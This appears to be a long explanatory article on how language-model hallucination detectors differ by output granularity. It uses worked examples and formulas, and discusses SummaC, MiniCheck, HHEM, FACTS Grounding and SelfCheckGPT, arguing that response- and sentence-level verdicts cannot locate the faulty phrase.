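# Hallucination detectors that judge whole sentences or documents, and why they cannot locate the error

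## What a hallucination detector judges: responses, sentences, claims and spans

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text is usually fluent, but some of it is wrong. Researchers call generated content a *hallucination* if it is false or if the available evidence does not support it. A hallucination detector is a program that judges whether a text contains hallucinations. Developers use detectors to compare models and to hold back bad answers before users see them.

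Hallucination detectors differ in method and in how much text each verdict covers. Some mark individual words, but many give one score for each sentence or one verdict for a whole response. A coarse detector, meaning one whose smallest output covers a whole sentence or more, can correctly detect an error without identifying which name, date or phrase is wrong.

Text can be judged by its *faithfulness*, which is agreement with a given source such as the article a model had to summarise, or by its *factuality*, which is agreement with the world. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how the field measures hallucination, ties factuality to a point in time because facts change. The same words can meet one standard and fail the other. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a case from news summarisation in which the article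 quotes a "Mr Juncker" and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Neither the title nor the first name appears in the article, so the summary is unfaithful at that point, though both details are true. If a summary copies a mistake from its source, it is faithful there but not factual.

### One biography, four kinds of output

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, explain their labelling with the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The date is true and the place is false. Set the sentence in a short biography of an invented painter, and suppose that everything else in it is correct:

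> Hugo Belmar was an Argentine painter. He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia. He taught drawing in Rosario for twenty years.

Four detectors that make no mistakes, each working with a different unit, would return the following.

| Unit | Output for the biography |
|---|---|
| Response | One verdict: the text contains a hallucination |
| Sentence | Three verdicts: correct, wrong, correct |
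| Claim | Six verdicts: "He was born in Ramos Mejia" is false, the other five claims are true |
| Span | Characters 34 to 44 of the second sentence, "Ramos Mejia" |

The response-level verdict is accurate, but a reader who wants to fix the text still has to check all of it. The sentence-level output narrows the search to ten words containing one true fact and one false one, but it doesn't show whether the date or the place is wrong.

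A claim is a short statement of one checkable fact, which a program extracts from the text and usually rewords. The six claims here are that Belmar was Argentine, that he was a painter, his date of birth, his place of birth, that he taught drawing in Rosario, and that he did so for twenty years. The claim-level detector picks out exactly the false one, but its output, "He was born in Ramos Mejia", does not appear in the biography as a continuous string. Someone still has to match the claim to the original words. Any reader can do that at a glance here, but doing it for a whole dataset takes considerable work. Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, align the claims with the original words, then checked and corrected the result by hand.

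A span is a stretch of consecutive characters or words defined by its start and end, so a span-level output gives a location in the text. Variants differ in the size of the unit they use. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines token-level detection as predicting a score between 0 and 1 for every token in the response, with higher scores for more suspect tokens. Yeh and colleagues use entities, by which they mean meaningful units such as "March 9, 1941" or "strategic thinking". Their entities average 1.63 words.

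### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

The experiments on detectors repeatedly use four measures, and a small example is enough to define them. Suppose a detector gives five sentences the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, where higher means more suspect, and the first and third sentences are wrong.

Turning scores into flags requires choosing a threshold. At 0.5, the detector flags the first two sentences and is right about one of them. *Precision*, the share of flags that are right, is therefore 1/2. *Recall*, the share of errors that the detector flags, is also 1/2. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector also flags the third sentence, which raises precision to 2/3 and recall to 1. *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so, as Luo and colleagues note, high recall cannot make up for poor precision.

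*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Two wrong and three correct sentences make six pairs. The wrong sentence scores higher in five of them, and in the sixth it scores 0.4 while the correct one scores 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

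All of these numbers depend on what the evaluators count. A detector that flags only the second sentence of the Belmar biography, and flags all of it, gets a perfect F1 of 1.0 if the unit is the sentence, because it has found the one wrong sentence and raised no false alarm. If the unit is the word, the same output flags ten words, of which two are wrong, so recall is still 1 but precision is 0.2 and F1 is 0.33. Belikova and Rykov give an illustration in which the same prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on the resolution of the annotation. A detector can therefore score high at sentence level without showing where in the sentence the error is.

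### How surveys sort the detectors

The 2024 survey by Luo and colleagues divides the field into token-level methods, which try to identify the exact token or name that is wrong, and sentence-level methods, which try to identify wrong sentences. Its overview table lists four token-level works and five sentence-level works. In this literature, however, "sentence-level" often just means "coarser than a token". For example, one of the five sentence-level works is HaluEval, a test collection that, according to *SHAM-Bench* (2026), covers several tasks but labels only whole responses.

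A year later, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, used three categories of detection: sequence-level, which judges an entire generation, and span-level and entity-level, which mark the faulty part. They also wrote that most detection methods operate at the sentence level.

The most detailed classification so far is Belikova and Rykov's, published in October 2026. It lists sixteen families of detector and gives the finest unit that each produces on its own (response, claim or span). Eight are classed as response-level, seven as span-level and one as claim-level. The table below condenses the sixteen families into nine rows and adds a last column for the piece of text that actually gets a separate score.

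| Family | Unit in *Mycelium* | Smallest text with its own score |
|---|---|---|
| A prompted model acts as judge | Response | Whole response |
| The model rates its own answer | Response | Whole response |
| Probes and geometric measures on the model's internal states (six families) | Response | Whole response, with some token-level exceptions |
| Splitting into claims, then checking each one | Claim | Reworded claim |
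| Estimating whether a source supports the text | Span | Sentence or whole text |
| Comparison with resampled answers | Span | Sentence or whole answer |
| Spread of meaning across resampled answers | Span | Whole answer or token, depending on the method |
| Token probabilities and attention weights (three families) | Span | Token or short run of tokens |
| A model fine-tuned to tag text | Span | Word, token or phrase |

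The middle column can lead readers to overestimate how many detectors find the wrong phrase, because Belikova and Rykov count a sentence as a kind of span, along with characters, words and entities. Their span-level families thus include SummaC and AlignScore, which estimate whether a source supports a text, and SelfCheckGPT, which compares each sentence with other answers from the same model. All three are coarse detectors in the sense used above, since they do not point to anything inside the sentence. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers to one question, is also listed in a span-level row, yet Yeh and colleagues had to leave it out of their comparison of entity detectors because it gives no score to any token.

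Probes are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes for each token. They are generally classed as response-level detectors, with a few exceptions. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) found one probing study that analysed token-level detection in depth and reported reliable predictions on data similar to the training data. The same paper called fine-grained detection underexplored and noted that earlier surveys had paid it little attention.

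This neglect is probably due partly to the cost of labels, since somebody has to mark the spans used to train or test a span-level detector. Rykov and colleagues estimate that labelling the question-answering part alone of RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 labelled responses, cost roughly 3,000 US dollars. They also report that the two annotators who read each response agreed in 91.8% of cases on whether it contained a hallucination, but in 78.8% on the spans. People, too, therefore find it harder to locate a hallucination than to tell whether a response contains one. *SHAM-Bench* reports that most earlier benchmarks either label only responses and sentences, or mark spans but for a single task.

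### Why a coarse verdict cannot be turned into a location

Coarse and fine outputs are not interchangeable, and the reason is a simple piece of logic. Annotators call a response wrong if any part of it is wrong. Write $z_i = 1$ if part $i$ is wrong and $z_i = 0$ if it is correct. The label of the whole is then

$$y = \max(z_1, z_2, \dots, z_n).$$

The labels of the parts determine the label of the whole, but the reverse is not true. The Belmar biography has six claims, each either right or wrong, so there are $2^6 = 64$ possible patterns. Only the pattern with no errors gives the label "correct". The other 63 all give the label "wrong", so when a response-level detector returns "wrong", its output doesn't show which of them occurred.

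Sentence-level output reduces the possible error patterns from 63 to three. If the verdicts are "correct, wrong, correct", then the date is wrong, the place is wrong, or both are. This is much more helpful to someone correcting the text, but it still doesn't tell them which claim is wrong. The number of patterns also rises quickly with the number of claims in a sentence, reaching 31 for a sentence with five.

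Replacing the yes-or-no label with a percentage does not help much. A detector that checks all six claims and reports only the average would score the biography 5/6, or 83% supported. Unlike the maximum, the average shows how many claims are wrong, but it still doesn't show which ones.

The asymmetry applies only to bad news. If a response-level detector returns "correct", and is right, then every part is correct and there is nothing left to locate. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, build this into their formal set-up. They treat a response as a bag of tokens with one label for the whole bag. In a bag without hallucination all tokens are negative; in a bag with hallucination only a few tokens are positive, and the label does not indicate which ones. Data from Rykov and colleagues suggest that "a few" is a fair description,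 at least for short answers. In their collection of about 64,000 answers, named PsiloQA, around 50,000 contain exactly one hallucinated span, and most spans are shorter than five words. (GPT-4o did the marking, on answers that models gave to factual questions without access to the source text.)

Belikova and Rykov note that localized predictions can usually be combined into a score for a sentence or a response, but a response-level decision cannot become faithful spans or claims "without an additional localization or decomposition stage". That stage is itself a finer detector, because it has to judge the parts one by one. The coarse verdict only indicates that the search is worth making. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), which labels hallucinations token by token, leaves sentence-level and document-level probes out of its comparison of methods because a single score cannot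 be mapped onto a sequence of tokens.

One serious objection is that a detector trained on whole-response labels could still score each token, and one might then read off the highest scores to find the error. HaMI, a method from Niu and colleagues, works this way. A small neural network scores every token from the model's hidden states. For each response, HaMI keeps the top-scoring tokens, about one in ten, and training raises their average score in wrong responses and lowers it in correct ones. A second term in the training objective keeps the scores of neighbouring tokens close together. The method produces token scores without anyone having to mark a span.

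Those scores may not show where the error is. The network is trained to tell wrong responses from correct ones, so it can rely on any token whose hidden state helps with that. That token could be the false place name, or it could be the full stop at the end, if the model's internal state there carries some trace of the mistake. Niu and colleagues measured AUROC on whole responses, with correctness labels from GPT-4.1, and the detector could do well on that test in either case. The approach may well locate errors, but only a test against marked spans could establish that.

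Some detectors of the same type never score individual tokens. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) distinguishes two methods. In the first, which HaMI follows, the detector scores each token and then pools the scores. In the second, which the paper adopts, the detector pools the hidden states of all tokens into one vector and scores only that vector. Both methods pool with a symmetric function, so reordering the token states does not change the verdict.

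### What length does to a response-level verdict

The longer the text, the less a response-level verdict tells anyone. Suppose a response makes $n$ claims and each is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that all are right is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The chance that a response with 25 claims contains at least one error is about 40% if 2% of claims are wrong, and about 72% if 5% are. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, reports averages of about 6 to 8 correct claims per response for four models. With 7 claims, the same two error rates give 13% and 30%. With 100 claims, they give 87% and more than 99%, so a detector that always returned "contains an error" would be right about that share of responses.

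The independence assumption is a simplification. Errors tend to cluster, since a model that describes the wrong person will get several facts wrong together. Clustering lowers the chance of at least one error for a given $p$, so the formula is then best read as an upper estimate, but the direction of the effect stays the same.

The search also gets harder. If a response makes 25 claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, a response with at least one error contains 1.7 on average. After a correct warning, the reader still has to find one or two false claims among 25.

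The error rate per claim can improve much more than the error rate per response. OpenAI's system card of April 2026 compares GPT-5.5 with the preceding GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but responses contained an error only 3% less often. According to the system card, this is because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. The formula gives the same pattern with invented numbers. If the error rate per claim falls from 5% to 4% while the response grows from 20 claims to 24, the share of responses with an error falls only from 64% to 62%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports both the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one, which seems sensible for anyone publishing such rates.

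### An early complaint: HaDes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected to coarse detection before ChatGPT was released. In *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, first posted in April 2021, they argued that detection at the level of sentences or documents may not give signals fine enough to stop false content in real time. They published the paper the following year with a dataset named HaDes.

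Liu and colleagues object mainly to the timing of sentence-level detection. A detector can judge a whole sentence only once it is complete, and by then the words "Ramos Mejia" are on the user's screen. They suggested that if a detector could identify the error at the token itself, the system might lower that token's probability and pick another, or steer the search among candidate continuations away from it.

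To make the task testable, the researchers masked words in Wikipedia passages and had BERT, a language model from 2018, fill the gaps with different words. Annotators then compared the new words with the original and decided whether the change had produced a hallucination. In one example, a woman's friends attend her funeral in 1926 and she gives birth to her first child in 1933, and the word "funeral" is labeled as the hallucination. Annotators agreed on 10,954 of 12,719 cases, and these went into the dataset; 54.5% of them were hallucinations. The detector could use the text on both sides of the marked words in the offline setting, but only the text before those words in the online setting, as it would have to during generation.

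In results tabulated by Luo and colleagues, now dated, the best model reached an accuracy of 72.8% offline and 71.6% online, where it could not see the text after the suspect words. The drop of only 1.2 points is encouraging for stopping errors as they arise.

HaDes made the task easier, however, by highlighting the suspect words, so the detector only had to decide whether they were wrong. The errors were also artificial. Liu and colleagues had first tried to annotate text that GPT-3 had written freely, but annotators struggled to agree without an original to compare it with. In more recent work, such as *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, the detector has to score every token of the response, so it must also find the error. Strong models such as GPT-5 supply the reference labels for that paper's evaluation samples.

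## Checking a text against its source: SummaC, MiniCheck, HHEM and model judges

The detectors that researchers tried on HaDes had no reference text, but many systems generate their output from one. A summariser starts from an article, and a *retrieval-augmented* system looks up passages for the language model to answer from. A detector can then compare the output with that source to judge its faithfulness.

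The older checkers of this kind build on *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers train models on large collections of sentence pairs to estimate the probabilities that the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. "Belmar was born in Mendoza on March 9, 1941" entails "Belmar was born in 1941", contradicts "Belmar was born in Ramos Mejia", and is neutral towards "Belmar taught drawing". A high entailment score means good support, so with these checkers a low score is the warning.

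### SummaC: a table of sentence pairs

Early attempts to check summaries with entailment models worked poorly. In one test, an off-the-shelf model told consistent summaries from inconsistent ones with 52% accuracy, little better than chance. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to input size, because the models were trained on single sentences but given whole articles. In the paper's opening example, the last sentence of a three-sentence summary has no support in the document, yet the model assigned entailment a probability of 0.91 when given the full document and summary at once.

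SummaC splits both texts before comparing them. The simpler of its two versions works in four steps:

1. Split the document into $M$ sentences and the summary into $N$ sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair and enter the probabilities $E_{ij}$ in a table with $M$ rows and $N$ columns.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest value in its column, which is the best support that any single source sentence gives it.
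4. Average these $N$ values.

As a formula, the score of the summary is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{i} E_{ij}.$$

For the opening example, the table looks like this.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
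| Best support | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The average of the bottom row is 0.67. Without the third sentence it would be 0.985.

The bottom row is more useful to an editor than the final score because it shows which sentence lacks support. Laban and colleagues describe this version as directly interpretable, which is true down to the level of the sentence. The table also shows where the support for a well-supported sentence comes from, but it helps much less with the sentence that failed. The highest entry in the third column is 0.04 and the next is 0.01, which is too small a gap to justify starting at source sentence 1.

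Because a single maximum can also be a fluke, the other version of SummaC uses all the values in a column. It sorts them into 50 bins, and a small trained layer turns the histogram into one score for the sentence. The program then averages the sentence scores as before. This version is more accurate, but a reader can no longer trace a low score back to a particular sentence in the source.

Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six collections of human-labelled summaries, with every label reduced to "consistent" or "inconsistent". They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of consistent summaries that a detector passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it catches. A detector that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The simple version scored 72.1% and the trained version 74.4%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method. These results are from 2021 and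 cover the summarisers of that time.

The experiments on input size have held up better. With one entailment model, balanced accuracy was 56.4% when the program compared the whole document with the whole summary, and 73.5% when the trained version compared single summary sentences with two source sentences at a time. With a better entailment model, however, comparing whole texts reached 72.1%, the same as the simple sentence-by-sentence version. Splitting apparently does less to improve the verdicts of good models, but it still provides a separate score for each sentence.

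### How an average hides a bad sentence

The final averaging step loses that information, and in a longer text it can lose the warning as well. Take a ten-sentence answer in which nine sentences score 0.95 and one, which is wrong, scores 0.10. The mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.95 + 0.10}{10} = 0.865,$$

which comfortably passes a threshold of 0.5. The good sentences have diluted the bad one.

In general, if one of $n$ sentences scores $b$ and all the others score $a$, the mean is $a - (a-b)/n$, so doubling the number of sentences halves the error's effect. With the scores above, even a two-sentence text with one error would pass a threshold of 0.5, because the mean of 0.95 and 0.10 is 0.525. In the ten-sentence answer, six sentences would have to be wrong before the mean fell below 0.5. The Belmar biography would also pass if its sentences scored 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95, because their mean is 0.65.

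The obvious alternative is the minimum, which judges a text by its worst sentence. Four invented ten-sentence texts show how the two differ.

| Text | Sentence scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error, cautious scores | Ten at 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One error | Nine at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.865 | 0.10 |
| Five errors | Five at 0.95, five at 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| No error, but the model misreads one sentence | Nine at 0.95, one at 0.10 | 0.865 | 0.10 |

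At a threshold of 0.5, all four texts pass on their mean score, including the one that is half wrong. The text with one error also has a higher mean than the faithful text with cautious scores. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would catch the text with one error, but it would also flag the faithful one. If the text with one error grew to twenty sentences with still only one error, its mean would rise to 0.91 and it would pass again.

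The minimum flags both texts with errors, and the program can report which sentence produced it. But it cannot distinguish one error from five, and it wrongly flags the last text. These false alarms become more common as texts get longer. If the entailment model gives a low score to 5% of correct sentences, independently, the minimum flags 14% of faithful three-sentence texts, 40% of those with ten sentences and 79% of those with thirty.

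Laban and colleagues, using the best match for each sentence as before, got a balanced accuracy of 68.8% when they took the minimum of a summary's sentence scores and 72.1% when they took the mean. Judging a summary by its *best* sentence gave 69.1%, slightly better than judging it by its worst, which suggests that the individual scores were noisy. These results don't show that the mean is better in general.

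The summaries in these collections usually have three sentences or fewer, so averaging does little to hide one bad sentence. Laban and colleagues also chose a separate threshold for each collection, and a threshold of 0.8 would catch the summary that scored 0.67. Averaging works much less well on a long answer with a fixed threshold of 0.5. A program that returned each sentence's score would avoid the choice.

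### Checking one sentence at a time: AlignScore and MiniCheck

Later work focused on making the sentence verdict more accurate. AlignScore, from 2023, is a model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4.7 million examples from many datasets. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a family of checkers that did better than AlignScore with 35,000 examples or fewer. A MiniCheck model scores a sentence against a document, and a threshold of 0.5 turns the score into "supported" or "unsupported". If there are several documents, the sentence counts as supported when at least one of them supports it.

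A sentence often contains several facts. In an example from the paper, the source is an interview about airline delays. One speaker predicts that airlines will blame the weather and labour problems. The other accepts the excuse about the weather but rejects the one about labour. According to the summary, some airlines argue that both are beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence contains four facts: what airlines argue about the weather, what they argue about labour, and the experts' disagreement on each. Only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is wrong, but the correct verdict for the whole sentence is "unsupported".

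This example is also hard for span detectors. The words "experts disagree" are correct for labour but wrong for the weather, so no span contains only the error. A list of claims would locate the error better.

To train a model to notice such partial failures, the researchers generated examples of them. GPT-3.5 split a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only in combination. GPT-4 then wrote a document that expressed all of these sentences in its own words and so supported the claim. Next, the researchers removed one of the two sentences behind a chosen fact and had GPT-4 write a new document from the rest. They kept the new document if GPT-4 confirmed that the fact no longer followed from it.

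They therefore knew which fact had lost its support in each of these examples, but they trained the model on a single label of 0 for the whole claim. That suited their goal of an accurate yes-or-no verdict, though it did not train the model to identify the unsupported fact.

On ten datasets with human labels, the largest MiniCheck model in the paper reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the roughly 13,000 test cases cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. These comparisons are also out of date now. On *SHAM-Bench*, a later MiniCheck model with seven billion parameters had a sentence-level F1 of 0.632, compared with 0.595 for AlignScore.

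Even a perfect sentence checker would not show the reader of the Belmar biography which part of a sentence is wrong. The biography's second sentence puts Belmar's birth in Ramos Mejia on March 9, 1941. Suppose the source contains the sentence "Belmar was born in Mendoza on March 9, 1941." The biography then has the right date and the wrong place, and its sentence might score 0.05. If the source instead put the birth in Ramos Mejia on June 2, 1938, the place would be right and the date wrong, and the score would be about as low. Entailment requires every part of the sentence to follow from the source, so an error in any part is enough to make the sentence fail.

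*MiniCheck* reports that most checkers return scores close to one end of the range, so a sentence that is half right is unlikely to score near 0.5. Even a score near 0.5 would not show which half is wrong.

The paper's limitations section describes locating an error within a claim as challenging. One remedy it suggests is to split the sentence into facts and check each of them. The researchers had already tested whether splitting made the sentence verdicts more accurate, and it made little difference. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points for GPT-4 and by 1.1 for AlignScore, and fell by 1.4 for the largest MiniCheck model. Since splitting also made checking take two to four times as much computation, they advised against it until it clearly improved accuracy.

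That advice fits their benchmark, which has one label per sentence. The program had to merge its verdicts on the separate facts into one before scoring, so it got no credit for identifying which fact was wrong. For someone who has to correct the sentence, checking each fact separately might well be worth two to four times the price.

Splitting a text also removes context. "He was born on March 9, 1941" is hard to check without knowing who "he" is. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to rewrite sentences so they could stand alone, which changed between 11% and 57% of them, depending on the dataset. The rewriting did not improve the verdicts on average, perhaps because the documents already made clear whom or what a sentence was about. *MiniCheck* still predicts that rewriting will matter when a system has to search for the documents first.

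### One verdict for the whole response: HHEM and FACTS Grounding

Other checkers return one result for everything the model wrote instead of judging each sentence. A widely used example is HHEM, a detection model from Vectara, which sells retrieval-augmented systems. HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. Vectara offers HHEM to customers and also uses it to rank language models on a public leaderboard.

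For the leaderboard, each language model is told to summarise the same articles using only the information in them. HHEM scores the summaries, and a model's hallucination rate is the percentage of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals do not count towards this rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised.

A new version of the leaderboard, launched in late 2025, uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also above 10%.

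The instructions allow a summary up to a fifth of the length of the article, or as many as 6,400 tokens for the longest articles. HHEM returns one score for the whole summary. A summary with a single wrong date and one that is mostly invented each count as one hallucinated summary.

Summary length can also distort the ranking. Longer texts are more likely to contain at least one error, so a model that writes longer summaries can get a higher hallucination rate than one that is equally accurate per claim. Vectara reports each model's average summary length, which helps readers allow for this. It also found higher rates for longer articles, but the cause is unclear because those articles are harder to summarise and also leave room for longer summaries.

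A model that reads the whole response at once does not average sentence scores, but it can still overlook a small error in an otherwise faithful text. The 0.91 score in SummaC's opening example is one such case. Vectara's *Hallucination detection commercial vs open source a deep dive* provides further evidence, though the company was comparing its own products. On hallucinated summaries from RAGTruth, the freely available HHEM-2.1 gave a median score of at least 0.643 at every source length tested, so it passed the typical bad summary. Its recall never exceeded 0.377.

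*SHAM-Bench* reports that RAGTruth's test summaries average 124 words, of which fewer than four are hallucinated. Dilution by the surrounding correct text is therefore a plausible explanation for the misses. It is not unavoidable in whole-text scoring, however, since the commercial HHEM-2.3 gave the same kind of summary a median score of at most 0.063 and had a recall of at least 0.758.

Prompting a language model to act as a judge is the other common way to check a whole response. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), from Google, is a benchmark that uses such judges. Human raters wrote requests for a summary, a rewrite or an answer to a question, each paired with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. The model under test writes a long response to each request. The judges first disqualify responses that do not fulfil the request, then count the remaining ones as accurate only if the document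 fully supports them. The final score combines the verdicts of several judge models to reduce the bias of any single one.

This rule is closer to taking the minimum than the mean, since one unsupported phrase is supposed to fail the entire response. In principle, supported text elsewhere in the response cannot offset that phrase, though a judge can still miss it. Combining judges does not help to locate it. One judge might reject the Belmar biography because of the birthplace and another because the judge misread the date. Both would return the same verdict, which would not show that they disagreed about the error.

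*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the benchmark, from December 2025, with the same requests and newer judge models. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5.2 led the ranking with 76.17%. A faithful response also loses the point if it fails to do what the user asked, so the remaining 24% or so is not all hallucinations.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe a similar move at Vectara in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Because existing detectors were too limited, they added a model judge and gave it examples of hallucinations marked by people to improve its verdict on the response.

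### Uses for which one verdict is enough

For many purposes, a verdict on the whole response is enough. If an assistant's answer fails the check, the operator can have the system withhold it or pass the question to a member of staff, whichever detail is wrong. A hospital that sends every suspect summary to a doctor needs a verdict to decide which ones to send, although knowing where the error is would help the doctor. A developer choosing between two models needs their error rates on the same task. Belikova and Rykov consider response-level judgments suitable for comparing models and filtering output, and *SHAM-Bench* calls them useful for screening.

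Detectors that judge whole sentences or documents also take little compute. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, according to *MiniCheck*, and checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 runs of an entailment model. In a speed test by Laban and colleagues on one graphics processor, a model that compared whole texts handled about 6,200 documents a minute, SummaC handled about 430, and a method that generated and answered questions about the text handled 23. However, the whole-text model was the least accurate of the three.

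The argument is strongest for short answers, because rejecting one wastes little and a reviewer has little text to search. It weakens as responses grow, because of the dilution and length problems discussed earlier. It also depends on what happens after the warning, since repairing a response requires changing particular words. Vectara sells a separate program, the Hallucination Corrector, for customers who want to make such repairs.

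### Whether a written explanation gives the location

Unlike SummaC and HHEM, a prompted judge can write down a reason for its verdict. For the Belmar biography, it might add that the source gives Mendoza as the birthplace, whereas the response gives Ramos Mejia. This explanation has the form of an error location because it names the wrong phrase, and a reader could use it to correct the text in seconds.

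The scores described so far do not measure how reliably a judge locates errors. FACTS Grounding compared its judges with a held-out test set to choose the best prompt, but the benchmark uses only the verdict. A judge that rejects the biography because of the date gets the same credit as one that rejects it because of the birthplace. Guessing can also look accurate, because in a sentence with two facts, one of them wrong, a judge that picked a fact at random would find the error half the time.

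*MiniCheck* suggests that explanations could make its verdicts easier to interpret, but leaves them to future work. It argues that a model must be able to detect errors before it can explain them reliably. That is surely right, but a model that detects errors may still explain them badly. It may classify a response correctly because the response is long and full of figures, then produce a plausible reason when the prompt requires one. If the model writes its verdict first, without reasoning beforehand, the reason it then gives cannot have contributed to the verdict.

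A judge's ability to locate errors could be tested on responses in which people have marked them. The judge would give a verdict and a reason, and the result would count as a success only if the reason named the marked phrase. If a judge correctly rejected 80 of 100 faulty responses but named the right phrase in only 50, its recall would be 0.8 as a response-level detector and 0.5 as a locator. Until someone has measured a given judge's recall as a locator, readers have to check its explanations against the source. The explanations can still save time, particularly if the judge quotes both the response and the passage that contradicts it.

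Free-form reasons take a lot of work to score because someone has to decide which words each reason refers to. Researchers can avoid this by using the judge as a span detector and asking it to mark the unsupported words, as *SHAM-Bench* does with GPT-5-mini.

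## Checking a text against resampled answers: SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

SummaC, MiniCheck and HHEM all compare a text with a source, but often there isn't one. A chatbot asked for a biography, for example, may well answer without consulting one. Another family of detectors therefore asks the same model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning. If the training data covered a painter's life well, the model should name the same birthplace each time. If not, it will still name a plausible town, but probably a different one on the next attempt.

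The answers can differ because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program then draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls the randomness. At 0 the program always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities.

### SelfCheckGPT: each sentence against twenty samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced a detector that researchers still use as a baseline. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on commercial models that do not reveal their token probabilities. The procedure has four steps:

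1. Generate the response that needs checking, at temperature 0.
2. Give the model the same prompt 20 more times, at temperature 1.
3. Compare each sentence of the response with each of the 20 samples, and combine the comparisons into a score for the sentence.
4. Average the sentence scores to get a score for the passage.

A high score is the warning here, whereas with the entailment checkers it was a low one.

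The five variants of SelfCheckGPT differ in the third step. The most accurate one prompts a language model with a sample and a sentence and asks whether the first supports the second. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With $N$ samples, and $x_i^n$ for the result of comparing sentence $i$ with sample $n$, the score of the sentence is

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n.$$

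For a passage of eight sentences, this takes 160 judge prompts on top of the 20 samples. A variant that needs less compute replaces the judge with an entailment model and averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence. It leaves out the "neutral" class, so if a sample never mentions the birthplace, it still computes a probability of contradiction from the other two classes, while a judge that follows its prompt should answer "no".

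### The WikiBio test set and its middle label

No standard test data existed at the time, so Manakul and colleagues made their own. They took 238 subjects from WikiBio, a collection of Wikipedia biographies, and had GPT-3 write an article about each. Annotators then gave each of the 1,908 sentences one of three labels:

- *Major inaccurate* (39.9%): the whole sentence is invented and has nothing to do with the subject.
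- *Minor inaccurate* (33.1%): some of the information is wrong, but the sentence does relate to the subject.
- *Accurate* (27.0%).

The sentence about Belmar's birth would get the middle label, which means that part of a sentence is wrong but doesn't show which part. Of the 1,392 faulty sentences, 631 (45%) have this label. For the main test, the researchers merged it with "major inaccurate".

The SelfCheckGPT paper measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score 73%, the share of sentences that are wrong. For whole passages, the paper averaged the sentence labels and calculated how closely the detector's scores correlated with that average.

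| Method | Basis of the sentence score | AUC-PR for wrong sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 73.0 | None |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | Average over the sentence | 83.2 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | Similarity to the closest sentence in each sample | 82.0 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, questions | Multiple-choice questions that the samples answer differently | 84.3 | 0.61 |
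| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | The word that is rarest across the samples | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | Probability that a sample contradicts the sentence | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | A model's yes-or-no answers | 93.4 | 0.78 |

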